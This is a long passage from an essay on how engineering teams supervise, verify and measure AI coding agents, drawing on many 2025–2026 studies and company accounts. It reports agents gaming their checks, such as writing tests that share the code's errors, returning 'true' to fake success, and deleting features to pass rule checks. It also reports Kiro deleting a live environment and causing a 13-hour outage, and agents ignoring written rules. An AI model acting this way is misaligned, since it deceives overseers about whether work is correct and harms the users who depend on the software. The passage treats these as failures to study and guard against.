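Osmani objects in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it. Bronsdon could reply that an agent can explain the code when needed. That may be enough for a podcast-editing tool, one of the projects Bronsdon maintains this way. It would be a poor plan for a shop whose refunds have stopped working, because the engineer would have to judge the agent's explanation of unfamiliar code while customers wait.

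### What makes a check independent

The notification service's tests passed because the agent based both the tests and the code on the same misreading of the spec. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes two more weaknesses in an agent's own tests. An agent that works until its tests pass may satisfy them without meeting their purpose. Even when the code is correct, the tests cover only what the agent thought of, so a later change can break untested behavior without anyone noticing.

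Shared mistakes like the one in the notification service are common in difficult work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs for engineering calculations and the checks that the agents had run on them. In 71 cases, the program and the calculation used to check it shared an unverified assumption or error.

A check is more independent if its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the code. Suppose a customer of the online shop buys two shirts at £20 each with a 10% discount, then returns one. The refund should be £18. If the agent overlooked the discount, its code will refund £20 and its test will probably check for £20. A person who works out the refund from the shop's policy will find the mistake. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) lists other sources of independent answers, including a trusted tool, a separate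 program that does the same job, and a round trip. For a round trip, the shop could read the exported order file back in and compare its totals with the database.

A team can also check its tests by deliberately putting faults into the code, a practice called mutation testing. If an engineer removes the line that limits the download to the customer's own orders and every test still passes, the tests don't protect against the worst failure, which is giving a customer other people's orders.

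Sion and April propose having a second agent check finished work, starting without having seen the first agent's conversation, code or tests. The second agent writes its own tests from the spec and may read the code only after those tests are final. When it finds a fault, it sends back an example of the failure but not the test itself, so the first agent can't tailor the code to pass it. A person then gets a report of what the second agent verified and what it could not.

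One study compared tests written by the original agent and by a fresh agent on three small services containing 46 planted faults. The fresh agent's tests caught more of the faults, though a few of those tests checked for the wrong behaviour. Switching to a model from another company did not increase the number caught. The study is small, but it suggests that a team should start with a fresh context and a clear spec before paying for a second vendor.

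### When nobody reads the code

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can access a business's systems, went further than Bronsdon. Its three-person AI team started in July 2025 with the aim of writing no code by hand. According to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the team's rules came to forbid people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy, the company's technology chief, calls the result a software factory.

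The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents took shortcuts such as "return true", an instruction that reports success without doing any work. StrongDM therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. The software runs through these scenarios many times, and a language model judges the results:

*satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs*

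StrongDM's product connects to services such as Slack and Google Drive, which limit how often outside software can use them. The team had agents build working imitations of six services, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to test on the real ones. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) reports seeing working demonstrations of this when the team was three months old. He compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which was always effective but expensive.

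This approach requires people who can describe everything that matters about the software's behaviour, and a large budget. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison notes that this comes to about $20,000 a month, and says the approach would interest him far less at that price.

An average score is also unsuitable for some requirements. Satisfying the user in 97 of 100 runs may be fine for a search page, but the software is unusable if the other three runs show a customer somebody else's orders. The scenarios also have to include the situations in which faults appear. At the shop, no number of runs with a single customer account would expose that fault. If the tests use an imitation of Slack that behaves differently from Slack, the software may fail only after release.

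Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticises StrongDM for using the same kind of technology to write software and to judge it, since the agents that write it and those that judge it may miss the same problem. Hidden scenarios make cheating harder but do not remove this risk. The article also warns that when such software fails, there may be nobody who remembers enough about it to understand why. It concedes that agents may write better code than people.

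McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents, so the factory's results are hard to judge. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026) reports that by June 2026 two of the factory's three founders had left to start a company that helps others build software factories. Its writer had doubted that good software could come from code nobody reads, and although the founders' demonstration shook him, he still had not fully accepted the idea. For now, checking only behaviour makes most sense for software that is easy to test and does little harm when it fails, so security software is a surprising place to start.

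### Who answers for an accepted change

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Orosz argues that the engineer is responsible in such cases, just as she would be if she crashed a server by deleting two lines in a text editor.

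The comparison is imperfect, because a text editor never deletes anything on its own. But the engineer is the one who can limit what an agent may do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study of the terms of service of companies that sell agents, which consistently make the user legally responsible for the code.

Liability to customers is less clear. According to Stanford Law School's article, software companies still limit their liability with contracts worded much as they were decades ago, even if no person has looked at the code. The article treats it as an open question whether the engineers, the model's maker or the company selling a security product should pay if an unreviewed fault in it lets an intruder in.

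A team can at least settle the matter internally by recording one person's name for every merge. That person should be able to say what the change does, what evidence shows that it works and what nobody checked. If software approves the change, the team should record the name of whoever allowed that kind of change to merge automatically. Meta lets RADAR approve a human-written change only if its author belongs to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who deal with failures as they happen.

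Putting an engineer's name on a change means little if the engineer had no time to review it. A manager who expects three engineers to merge 60 pull requests a day has in effect decided that nobody will read most of them, and should be held responsible for that decision when one goes wrong.

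## Making corrections last and coaching the people

A developer usually remembers a correction, but an agent's next run starts with only the task, the standing instructions and the codebase. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of such instructions, describes them as a long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules in every session. People still have to decide what to put in the instructions and remove what is no longer true.

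### Turning a correction into a rule and a check

Suppose an agent at the online shop adds refund emails and writes its own code to send them instead of using the function that sends order confirmations. The engineer points this out and the agent fixes it. Two weeks later, another agent makes the same mistake with delivery notices.

She first has the code fixed and looks for other places with the same fault. In *What do managers even do now?*, Cate (2026) advises engineers who run agents: "Not the bug, the bug class."

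Next she decides whether to write a rule. Anthropic's documentation, as cited in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), recommends updating the instructions when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a developer repeats a correction from an earlier session. But *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) warns against adding a rule before checking whether the instructions contributed to the failure. If the spec was vague, she should rewrite it. If the instructions use a function's old name, she should correct that line.

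Neither applies here, so she adds a rule: "Send customer email only through the order-confirmation function." She also records that two agents wrote their own versions in October, and that one of them emailed customers who had closed their accounts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving every rule an owner, a reason and a failure it is meant to affect.

The rule belongs in a file that the harness loads automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents opened a project's separate policy file in only 3.5% of 347 runs. When given the rules directly, they reliably added a step such as running a check, but none reliably withdrew a contribution when the rules required it.

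Finally, she turns the rule into an automatic check. A few lines of code can make the build fail whenever any other file imports the mail library. The error message should name the right function, because the next agent will read it. Thoughtworks reports an experiment in which agents fixed fewer than half of the problems when given the raw output of a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules. They fixed about 90% when the output came as step-by-step instructions.

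The check is worth the trouble because agents ignore many written rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,053 instructions from public projects with the code that agents later committed. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. These figures are rough, because half of the instructions came up in three commits or fewer, and only 71% of the spot-checked measuring scripts worked correctly. The split between "always" and "never" persisted among instructions that came up at least five times, so an agent's obeying three rules is weak evidence that it will obey a fourth.

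In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) tested software that turns written rules into checks and reports violations as agents work. Across 300 tasks from 12 projects, agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when they used the software, compared with 67.0% when they only had the rules in writing and 50.3% when a model was asked to review its own compliance. Sharma built the software, so this isn't an independent test, but the result fits with how agents use failing tests.

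An agent can satisfy a check by deleting the feature that breaks the rule, so a reviewer should look at what the agent deleted as well as what it changed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) examines this danger and also reports that nine free analysis tools together detected only 8 of 31 planted defects, so a team will probably have to write checks for its own rules.

### Deleting rules that no longer help

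Adding a rule is easy, but deleting one feels risky. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed the instruction files of 1,867 projects and found that the average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. The older a rule was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Most deletions happened during wholesale rewrites, after which the files started growing again.

Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why they added a rule. They could remove the rule and see whether anything breaks, but if two rules cover the same problem, removing either one looks harmless while removing both does damage. To be certain, a maintainer would have to test every combination of rules. The median file has 39 rules, so there are 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations.

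Recording the reason for each rule avoids most of this work. Chakrabarti had agents maintain lists of rules for artificial writing tasks over 51 rounds. Lists without reasons ended up more than three times as long as necessary, while lists with reasons were only 1.4% too long. Both kinds satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, so the extra rules didn't help. In real projects, only 0.9% of rules came with a reason.

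New models can also make a rule unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 agent failures over six weeks in a personal repository of documents and scripts, then replayed five of them with and without the fix. One rule required agents to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three runs without the rule. The older Sonnet 4.5 overestimated how long work would take in two of three runs, both with and without a written rule against inflated estimates. An automatic check did help. Agents left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without it, and in neither of the two runs that finished with it.

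These are tiny samples from one person's files, but the 30 main replays took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. After each model upgrade, the engineer at the shop could likewise rerun, without the rule, the task that once went wrong. If several runs succeed, she can delete the rule, and the automatic check will still catch a relapse.

An outdated rule in an instruction file can lead agents to break working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instructions asked for one convention while all the existing code used another. Agents followed the outdated instructions in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the instructions anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the instructions in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of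 those 20.

Adding one sentence that told agents to follow the existing code and report any conflict raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in all of these projects, the code was right and the instructions were out of date. At the shop, the email rule is newer than some of the code. If the engineer added Xu and Wu's sentence before cleaning up the old code, agents might copy that code.

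### OpenAI's five-month project

OpenAI built a product around lasting corrections. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how a team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

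In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from April 2026, Lopopolo says that the first month and a half of the project went ten times slower than working by hand. The engineers had ruled out writing code themselves, so whenever Codex failed, they asked what it lacked, such as a tool, a document or a smaller first step, and had Codex add it.

At first the team put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md. The file took up space in the context window that the agent needed for the task and the code, and when everything in it was marked as important, the agent could not tell what mattered. Rules went out of date and people stopped maintaining them. The file was also hard to check for errors automatically.

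The team replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans, product specs and quality grades for each part of the software. Automatic checks confirm that the documents link to each other and are up to date. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

Documentation alone did not keep the code consistent, so the team also enforced its architecture. Each area of the product has six layers in a fixed order: data types, configuration, storage, business logic, runtime and the screens that users see. Codex wrote linters that reject any dependency breaking this order. At the shop, a similar rule could stop the code that calculates refunds from depending on the page that displays them. Lopopolo notes that teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

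Even so, Codex copied whatever it found in the repository, including bad code. The team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working time, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote down firm principles, such as using shared utilities instead of writing new ones. Background agents now search for violations on a schedule and open small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

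The April interview includes a good example of a lasting correction. When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo had Codex fix it and also change the reliability documentation to require a timeout on every network call. By then, people reviewed most code only after it was merged, but a person still had to approve a quick test of the app before each release.

A new model could also disrupt a setup that had worked. GPT-5.3 could run commands in the background and was less likely than earlier models to wait for slow ones, so the team spent a week shortening the build, which turns the code into a working app, to under a minute.

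OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an obvious interest in this story. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers, and nobody also built it by hand for comparison. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, points out that the measures mostly concern code quality and finds too little about verifying what the software does. Lopopolo does describe agents that operate the app and record videos of a bug before and after the fix, but gives no figures for how many bugs reached users. Lopopolo also says the team does not yet know how coherent the design will stay over the years, and that others should not expect the same results without a similar investment.

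### Whether standing instructions improve results

Three experiments tested part of this approach by giving agents the same tasks with and without an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) ran four agents on 438 tasks. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Codex repeat 124 changes of at most 100 lines. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects.

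| Experiment | Effect on success | Effect on cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files written by agents | 0.5% and 2% lower on two sets of tasks, possibly by chance | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files written by developers | 2.4% higher, possibly by chance | Cost up by at most 19% |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 29%, median output tokens down 17% |
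| Khatri | Claude Code 53% to 56%, Codex 59% to 57%, both possibly by chance | Little overall change |

The files made no clear difference to whether agents completed a task. The cost results conflict, perhaps because Lulla and colleagues used only very small changes and only files that described the project's structure and conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with a file ran more tests and read more code, which would explain the higher costs.

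The agents did follow simple instructions about tools. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task; otherwise they almost never did. But descriptions of the codebase didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out agent-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to what the project's documentation doesn't already cover.

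Khatri found a good example in one project's file, which warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, in five tasks, but it makes sense because an agent can't tell how slow a test suite is until it has run it.

These results support OpenAI's short map less than one might expect. Khatri also tried giving agents a set of documents to consult when needed, much as OpenAI does, and the agents did no better. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect from file length, but their longest file had about 2,000 words, and OpenAI's failed file may have been much longer. The evidence for automatic checks is stronger, because Sharma measured a clear gain from them.

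But the three experiments counted a task as a success if the code passed its tests. An agent that wrote its own email code would pass, and the shop's engineer would still have to remove that code. OpenAI's team wanted 1,500 changes to fit together, which none of the experiments measured. A team can reasonably keep a short file of rules and warnings, as long as it doesn't expect the file to make the agent a better programmer.

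### Learning judgement when agents do the beginner's work

All these rules came from people who knew what good code looks like, which they learned largely by doing work that agents now do. A beginner who spends two days on a small bug reads unfamiliar code, guesses wrong, breaks something else and hears from a colleague why the obvious fix was a bad idea. An agent may fix the same bug in ten minutes, but a beginner who approves the result misses most of what they would have learned by fixing it themselves.

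At the June 2026 retreat, several groups independently raised the fear that if senior engineers work only with agents, junior engineers will lose the practice that taught earlier generations judgement. Thoughtworks calls this an "apprenticeship crisis". The participants also thought that senior engineers do well with agents because they can already recognise good work, so this skill becomes more valuable even as it gets harder to learn. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements of what juniors can do.

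Automatic checks add to the problem. When the shop's build rejects a second piece of email code, the agent corrects it within a minute and no one on the team sees the mistake. A junior engineer would once have made that mistake herself and learned about the closed accounts. Engineers can still learn part of that lesson if they read the recorded reason.

Thoughtworks recommends learning checkpoints and having several people work on one task together. A manager could also build practice into ordinary work:

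- A junior engineer writes the acceptance checks for a feature before any agent starts, and a senior engineer adds the ones she missed.
- She reviews an agent's pull request alone, then compares her comments with a senior colleague's.
- She fixes some bugs by hand, with an agent available to answer questions but not to edit the code.

These exercises are untested suggestions. Unlike approving finished work, they all make her commit to a judgement before she sees somebody else's. They also take time, and a manager who assigns a two-day bug to a beginner has to defend that choice to people who know an agent could have fixed it in a few hours.

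### What engineering managers still do

Experienced engineers need attention too. After the Christmas holidays, a newer model raised the output of Lopopolo's team from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day to between five and ten. Lopopolo told Latent Space that constantly switching between agents was very taxing and left him "pretty tapped out" by evening, and that it was hard to stop giving them work. The team responded by building Symphony, software that starts and supervises the agents. If a person rejects a pull request, the team looks for the cause of the failure, then Symphony discards the work and starts again.

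Most teams can't build such a system in a few weeks, but a manager can limit how many runs each engineer keeps open and make it normal to leave agents idle overnight. The strain won't show in output figures, since an exhausted engineer who approves everything may look like the most productive person on the team. The manager has to ask engineers about it, and a useful question is which recent change they approved but couldn't explain.

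de Moll (2026), in *Long live the engineering manager*, an article by an engineering manager, happily gives up status updates and progress tracking to AI. The work that remains includes setting expectations, coaching, choosing priorities and translating between teams and senior leaders. De Moll saw what happens without it during two periods of parental leave. Both times the teams were strong and had detailed handover notes, and nothing major broke. But expectations became vaguer, engineers had to leave their code to coordinate with others, and senior leaders got drawn into daily details.

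This is one manager's account of her own usefulness, and it doesn't prove the work requires a full-time manager. De Moll accepts that senior engineers can do some of it. The argument that this work matters more with agents is plausible, because a misunderstood priority, like an unclear spec, now wastes more effort.

Some teams at the retreat tracked the time spent producing code separately from the time spent waiting for decisions. Developers were producing far more, but delivery was no faster because work was held up waiting for decisions. When the shop's sixth agent stopped with a question about refunded orders, for example, the engineering manager may have been best placed to get an answer from the finance department.

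Cate argues that engineers who run agents now need some of a manager's skills. They have to take responsibility for work they did not do in detail. To do that, they need to notice where information gets lost and build a process that prevents it. A process spreads judgement across a team instead of developing it one person at a time through relationships. An engineering manager can teach these skills by going through a failed run with an engineer and asking what would have prevented that kind of failure.

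The manager also has to decide who owns the shared instructions and checks. Thoughtworks reports that they decay like any code without an owner, but that putting a central team in charge of them could recreate the old separation between the people who write software and the people who run it. At the shop, one engineer could own the email rule because she knows why it exists. When she moves to another team, her manager has to make sure somebody else takes it over.

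## Measuring whether the arrangement pays

Specs, reviews, shared rules and coaching take people's time, and the agents cost money to run. The online shop's finance department will eventually ask the engineering manager whether the arrangement is worth it. The number of pull requests merged last month is the easiest figure to look up, but it is a poor way to answer that question.

### How output counts mislead

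When people wrote all the code, counts of lines, commits and pull requests gave a rough idea of effort, though they never measured value. Ten merged pull requests probably meant a couple of weeks' work that somebody had thought worth doing. An agent can produce ten overnight whether or not anybody wants them, and all these counts are easy to inflate.

| Count | How to raise it without delivering more |
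|---|---|
| Lines of code | Copy a function instead of reusing it, or let the agent write tests that repeat each other |
| Commits | Have the agent save its work after every small edit |
| Pull requests | Split one change into five, or merge a faulty change and then its correction |
| Tokens used | Run agents on work that nobody needs |

This can happen without dishonesty. If a team asks its agents for smaller pull requests because they are easier to review, its pull request count rises even though it delivers the same software.

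Counting only merged pull requests is of limited help. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 merged pull requests by Claude Code users. Developers had merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account, so for these developers a merge mostly shows that they were satisfied with their own work.

Companies still draw large conclusions from such counts. Orosz reports that Uber's heaviest users of agents produced 52% more pull requests than engineers who used AI less. Uber's analysis did not cover quality, and busy engineers may use every tool more. Uber's chief executive nevertheless said that he had never seen such a change in productivity and that in five years he might buy more agents instead of hiring engineers.

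At Meta, managers now see each engineer's token use when they discuss performance, which rewards engineers for spending more on tokens. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes a news report that Meta's top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

### Five measures to use instead

The Kiro team also found that people game counts of lines of code and pull requests. Doerrfeld considers rollbacks, repeated prompts and customer outcomes better signals. Below is one workable set of definitions for these signals and two other measures.

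| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving changes | Merged changes that nobody has reverted or had to repair within 30 days | Unwanted code survives if other features depend on it |
| Rollback rate | Releases the team had to withdraw, divided by all releases | A team can lower it by leaving faults in place |
| Repeated prompts | Further instructions an engineer gives because the result was wrong or incomplete, per accepted change | It falls if engineers accept poor work |
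| Time from request to use | The time from somebody asking for a feature to the first customer using it | Small requests make a team look fast |
| Customer outcome | The change in whatever the feature was supposed to improve | It takes time to appear and may have other causes |

Software can automatically count some of the merged changes that survive. Hua treats a pull request as reverted if, within 30 days, a later one has "revert" in its title and refers to the first by title or number. This rule would miss a repair titled "Correct refund total", so a small team should check its merged changes by hand once a month.

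The shop's unwanted notification service would count as a surviving change, and only the customer outcome would reveal the problem. For the download button, the shop could count the emails in which customers ask for their order history. If 40 arrive in the week before the release and 35 in a week one month later, the button has done little, however sound its code is. Features will often have this little effect. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), from Google's research programme on software delivery, cites research suggesting that only about a third of released features increase revenue.

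Anthropic's Fung recommends tracking how soon new colleagues become effective, how long pull requests take and what share of commits Claude assisted. The first two can reveal a problem, such as a build system that can't keep up. The third measures only how much people use Claude, which Anthropic sells, and Fung warns against confusing throughput with success.

A team needs a few weeks of these figures from before it changes anything. Otherwise it has nothing to compare the new ones with.

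### Cost per surviving change

The first measure becomes more useful when the team sets it against what it spent:

*cost per surviving change = (agent cost + human time) ÷ changes that last*

In a hypothetical example, agents make ten changes for the shop. Each change uses $8 of computing and half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so the ten cost $580. Six are still in place after 30 days, so the cost per surviving change is about $97.

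| What the shop changes | Total cost | Surviving changes | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $580 | 6 | $97 |
| Computing cost halves | $540 | 6 | $90 |
| Attention halves | $330 | 6 | $55 |
| Better specs let eight changes survive | $580 | 8 | $73 |

Attention costs the shop far more than the model does here, so a cheaper model would save little. A model that costs twice as much would pay for itself if it raised the number of surviving changes from six to seven, because each would then cost $94.

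The formula can make skimming, the easiest way to halve attention, look like a saving because it leaves out the cost of cleaning up failures. Suppose the engineer skims and only four changes survive. The cost per surviving change is then about $83, which still looks better than the $97 for careful review. If each failure takes two hours to find and undo, the cost per surviving change rises to $230 with careful review and $383 with skimming.

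The same calculation works for comparing agents with writing the code by hand. If a developer needs three hours for a comparable change and nine in ten survive, each surviving change costs about $356, including clean-up. In this example, agents cost less than that if the engineer checks their work properly and more if she skims it. The shop should use its own figures, and it should compare similar kinds of work because agents may get all the easy jobs.

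### The limit on overall speed

Even very fast agents may not bring a feature to customers much sooner. Suppose a feature takes ten working days from request to release, and coding takes two of them. The rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.2 days and the whole feature takes 8.2, so delivery takes 18% less time. In general:

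*new time ÷ old time = (1 − coding's share) + coding's share ÷ speed-up*

If coding takes up 20% of the time needed to deliver a feature, even instant coding would save only 20% of that time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an engineer who applied the same reasoning to computers with several processors. The saving is also easy to lose. If agents save less than two days of coding but their code waits two days longer for review than a colleague's would, the feature arrives later than before.

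The law limits how quickly a team can finish one feature, but the team can still work on several features at once. An engineer freed from two days of coding can start something else, and the team will deliver more as long as its reviewers and testers can keep up.

### Early experiments and METR's slowdown

Researchers have measured productivity in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. In their review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different markers of productivity, with a typical study using about five. They conclude that AI assistants can help but that the evidence supports no simple answer.

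The early experiments tested assistants that suggested code while a person typed. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the most repeated figure of those years came from a study by GitHub's own researchers, in which 95 developers built a small web server and those with GitHub's assistant finished 55% faster. Cui and colleagues found roughly half that gain in a larger field experiment in three organisations.

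Then METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found the opposite in a 2025 trial, which Willison described at the time. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them faster. The result, which people still quote, describes the tools of early 2025, before most developers worked with agents that run unattended.

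METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, all paid $50 an hour. They did more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, for reasons that will trouble anyone who tries the same thing at work:

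- More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part kept back some tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One avoided any that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 without it.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it. One finished none of those tasks.
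- Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran could not say how long the first task had taken.

The second problem had also occurred to some extent in the first trial. One of its developers writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* of holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. TFD (2026) reanalysed the newer data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to speed up. If the missing tasks resemble those with the 12% gain, the true gain is larger than METR's raw figures suggest, by an unknown amount.

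METR has less of a stake in the answer than a company that sells agents, though AI companies give it model access and tokens. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

### Evidence from companies at work

Company records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up their tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used Microsoft's records to study the adoption of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that works from the command line. They estimated how many pull requests engineers who started using either tool in the second week of January 2026 would have merged without it, based on colleagues who used neither. Through the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more than that estimate, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain did not clearly fade over the four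 months.

The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. A check with a made-up start date in October 2025 found no difference between the two groups, which suggests that they were not already diverging. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the tools on three days, and 50% more when they used them on five or more, than in weeks without them. However, spending more time coding in a week would raise both the number of days of tool use and the amount merged. An earlier Microsoft study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), adjusted for the time each engineer spent coding and still found more pull requests in weeks of heavier use.

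Both teams work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The newer study reports a gain from Copilot CLI more than twice that from Claude Code, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in that comparison. The study is still good evidence that agents lead engineers to merge more code, but, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how much of that code was worth having.

Hua, at Harvard University, studied whether a better model helps people who already use agents. In June 2026 a US export control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test. Hua followed 297 of them and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily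 be chance. In a separate comparison, developers who upgraded to a new model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, which could also be chance.

The better model may still have been useful. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged 93% of their pull requests within a week, and nearly always made that decision themselves, so the rate could hardly rise. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the order, and afterwards only 27% of these users' pull requests named it. A better model might require less attention or produce changes that last longer, but merge rates would not measure either. A team can check for these benefits by comparing the cost per surviving change before and after an upgrade.

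### What the newest DORA report adds

DORA's 2026 report on returns relies mainly on a survey from 2025. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative material. Greater AI use was most strongly associated with people reporting that they were more effective, and next most strongly with unstable software, meaning releases that fail or need rework. It was also associated with higher throughput. These are associations between survey answers. Google, which paid for the work, sells AI models and the cloud services they run on.

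DORA expects productivity to dip after a team adopts AI, then rise above its old level. It attributes the dip to learning, to a "verification tax" of checking plausible code, and to tests and approvals that can't handle the extra volume. It is reasonable, then, not to give up after a month. But a manager could use the expected dip to excuse any bad result, since DORA does not predict how deep or long it will be. The team should decide in advance when it expects improvement.

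DORA's sample calculation shows how much an estimated return can depend on one guess. An imaginary company gains $11 million a year because its developers save time and it can hire fewer new ones. Six extra features bring in almost $1 million. The company also goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure still takes four hours to fix at $100,000 an hour, the extra failures add about $344,000 in losses, more than a third of what the new features earn.

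The $11 million is by far the largest figure, and it depends on time saved, which METR found hard to measure. DORA also counts the saved time twice, once as avoided hiring and once as the source of extra features. It acknowledges the risk of double counting and advises treating the result as the start of a discussion.

### Why individual gains shrink at team level

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations delivered no faster. Faros AI sells software that measures engineering teams. If both figures describe the same work, each task took about 64% more pull requests than before, so much of the increase in pull requests came from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

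Some of the work also moves to other people. Suppose one of the shop's engineers goes from five pull requests a week to ten, and a colleague spends 45 minutes reviewing each. Her figures double, but her colleagues lose nearly four hours a week that they used to spend on their own features. The team's net gain is the work she added minus the work they dropped, which no individual's figures show.

The extra code then has to get through every step after review. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in merged changes led Spotify to review its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases. Not every team is ready for this. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) examined more than 28 million automated build and test runs from September 2025 and found much more activity but a widening gap between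 organisations. CircleCI sells the service that performs such runs, as well as the new kind of automated checking that the report recommends.

People also use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this does not save her a week if she would never have spent that week on it. According to Angels Den, a site for start-up investors, respondents' median estimates were that they worked three times as fast and produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR (2026) analyzed sessions from seven of its own employees and estimated that they finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code, but it treats even those figures as an upper limit on their real gain.

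Self-reports don't agree on the direction of change either. DX's *AI in engineering* finds developers reporting larger time savings every quarter. In an Atlassian survey, the share who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). DX and Atlassian both sell tools to software teams. Engineers' estimates of the time they save are useful for learning how they feel about the agents, but a manager should not use them in a budget.

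### Checking as the scarce input

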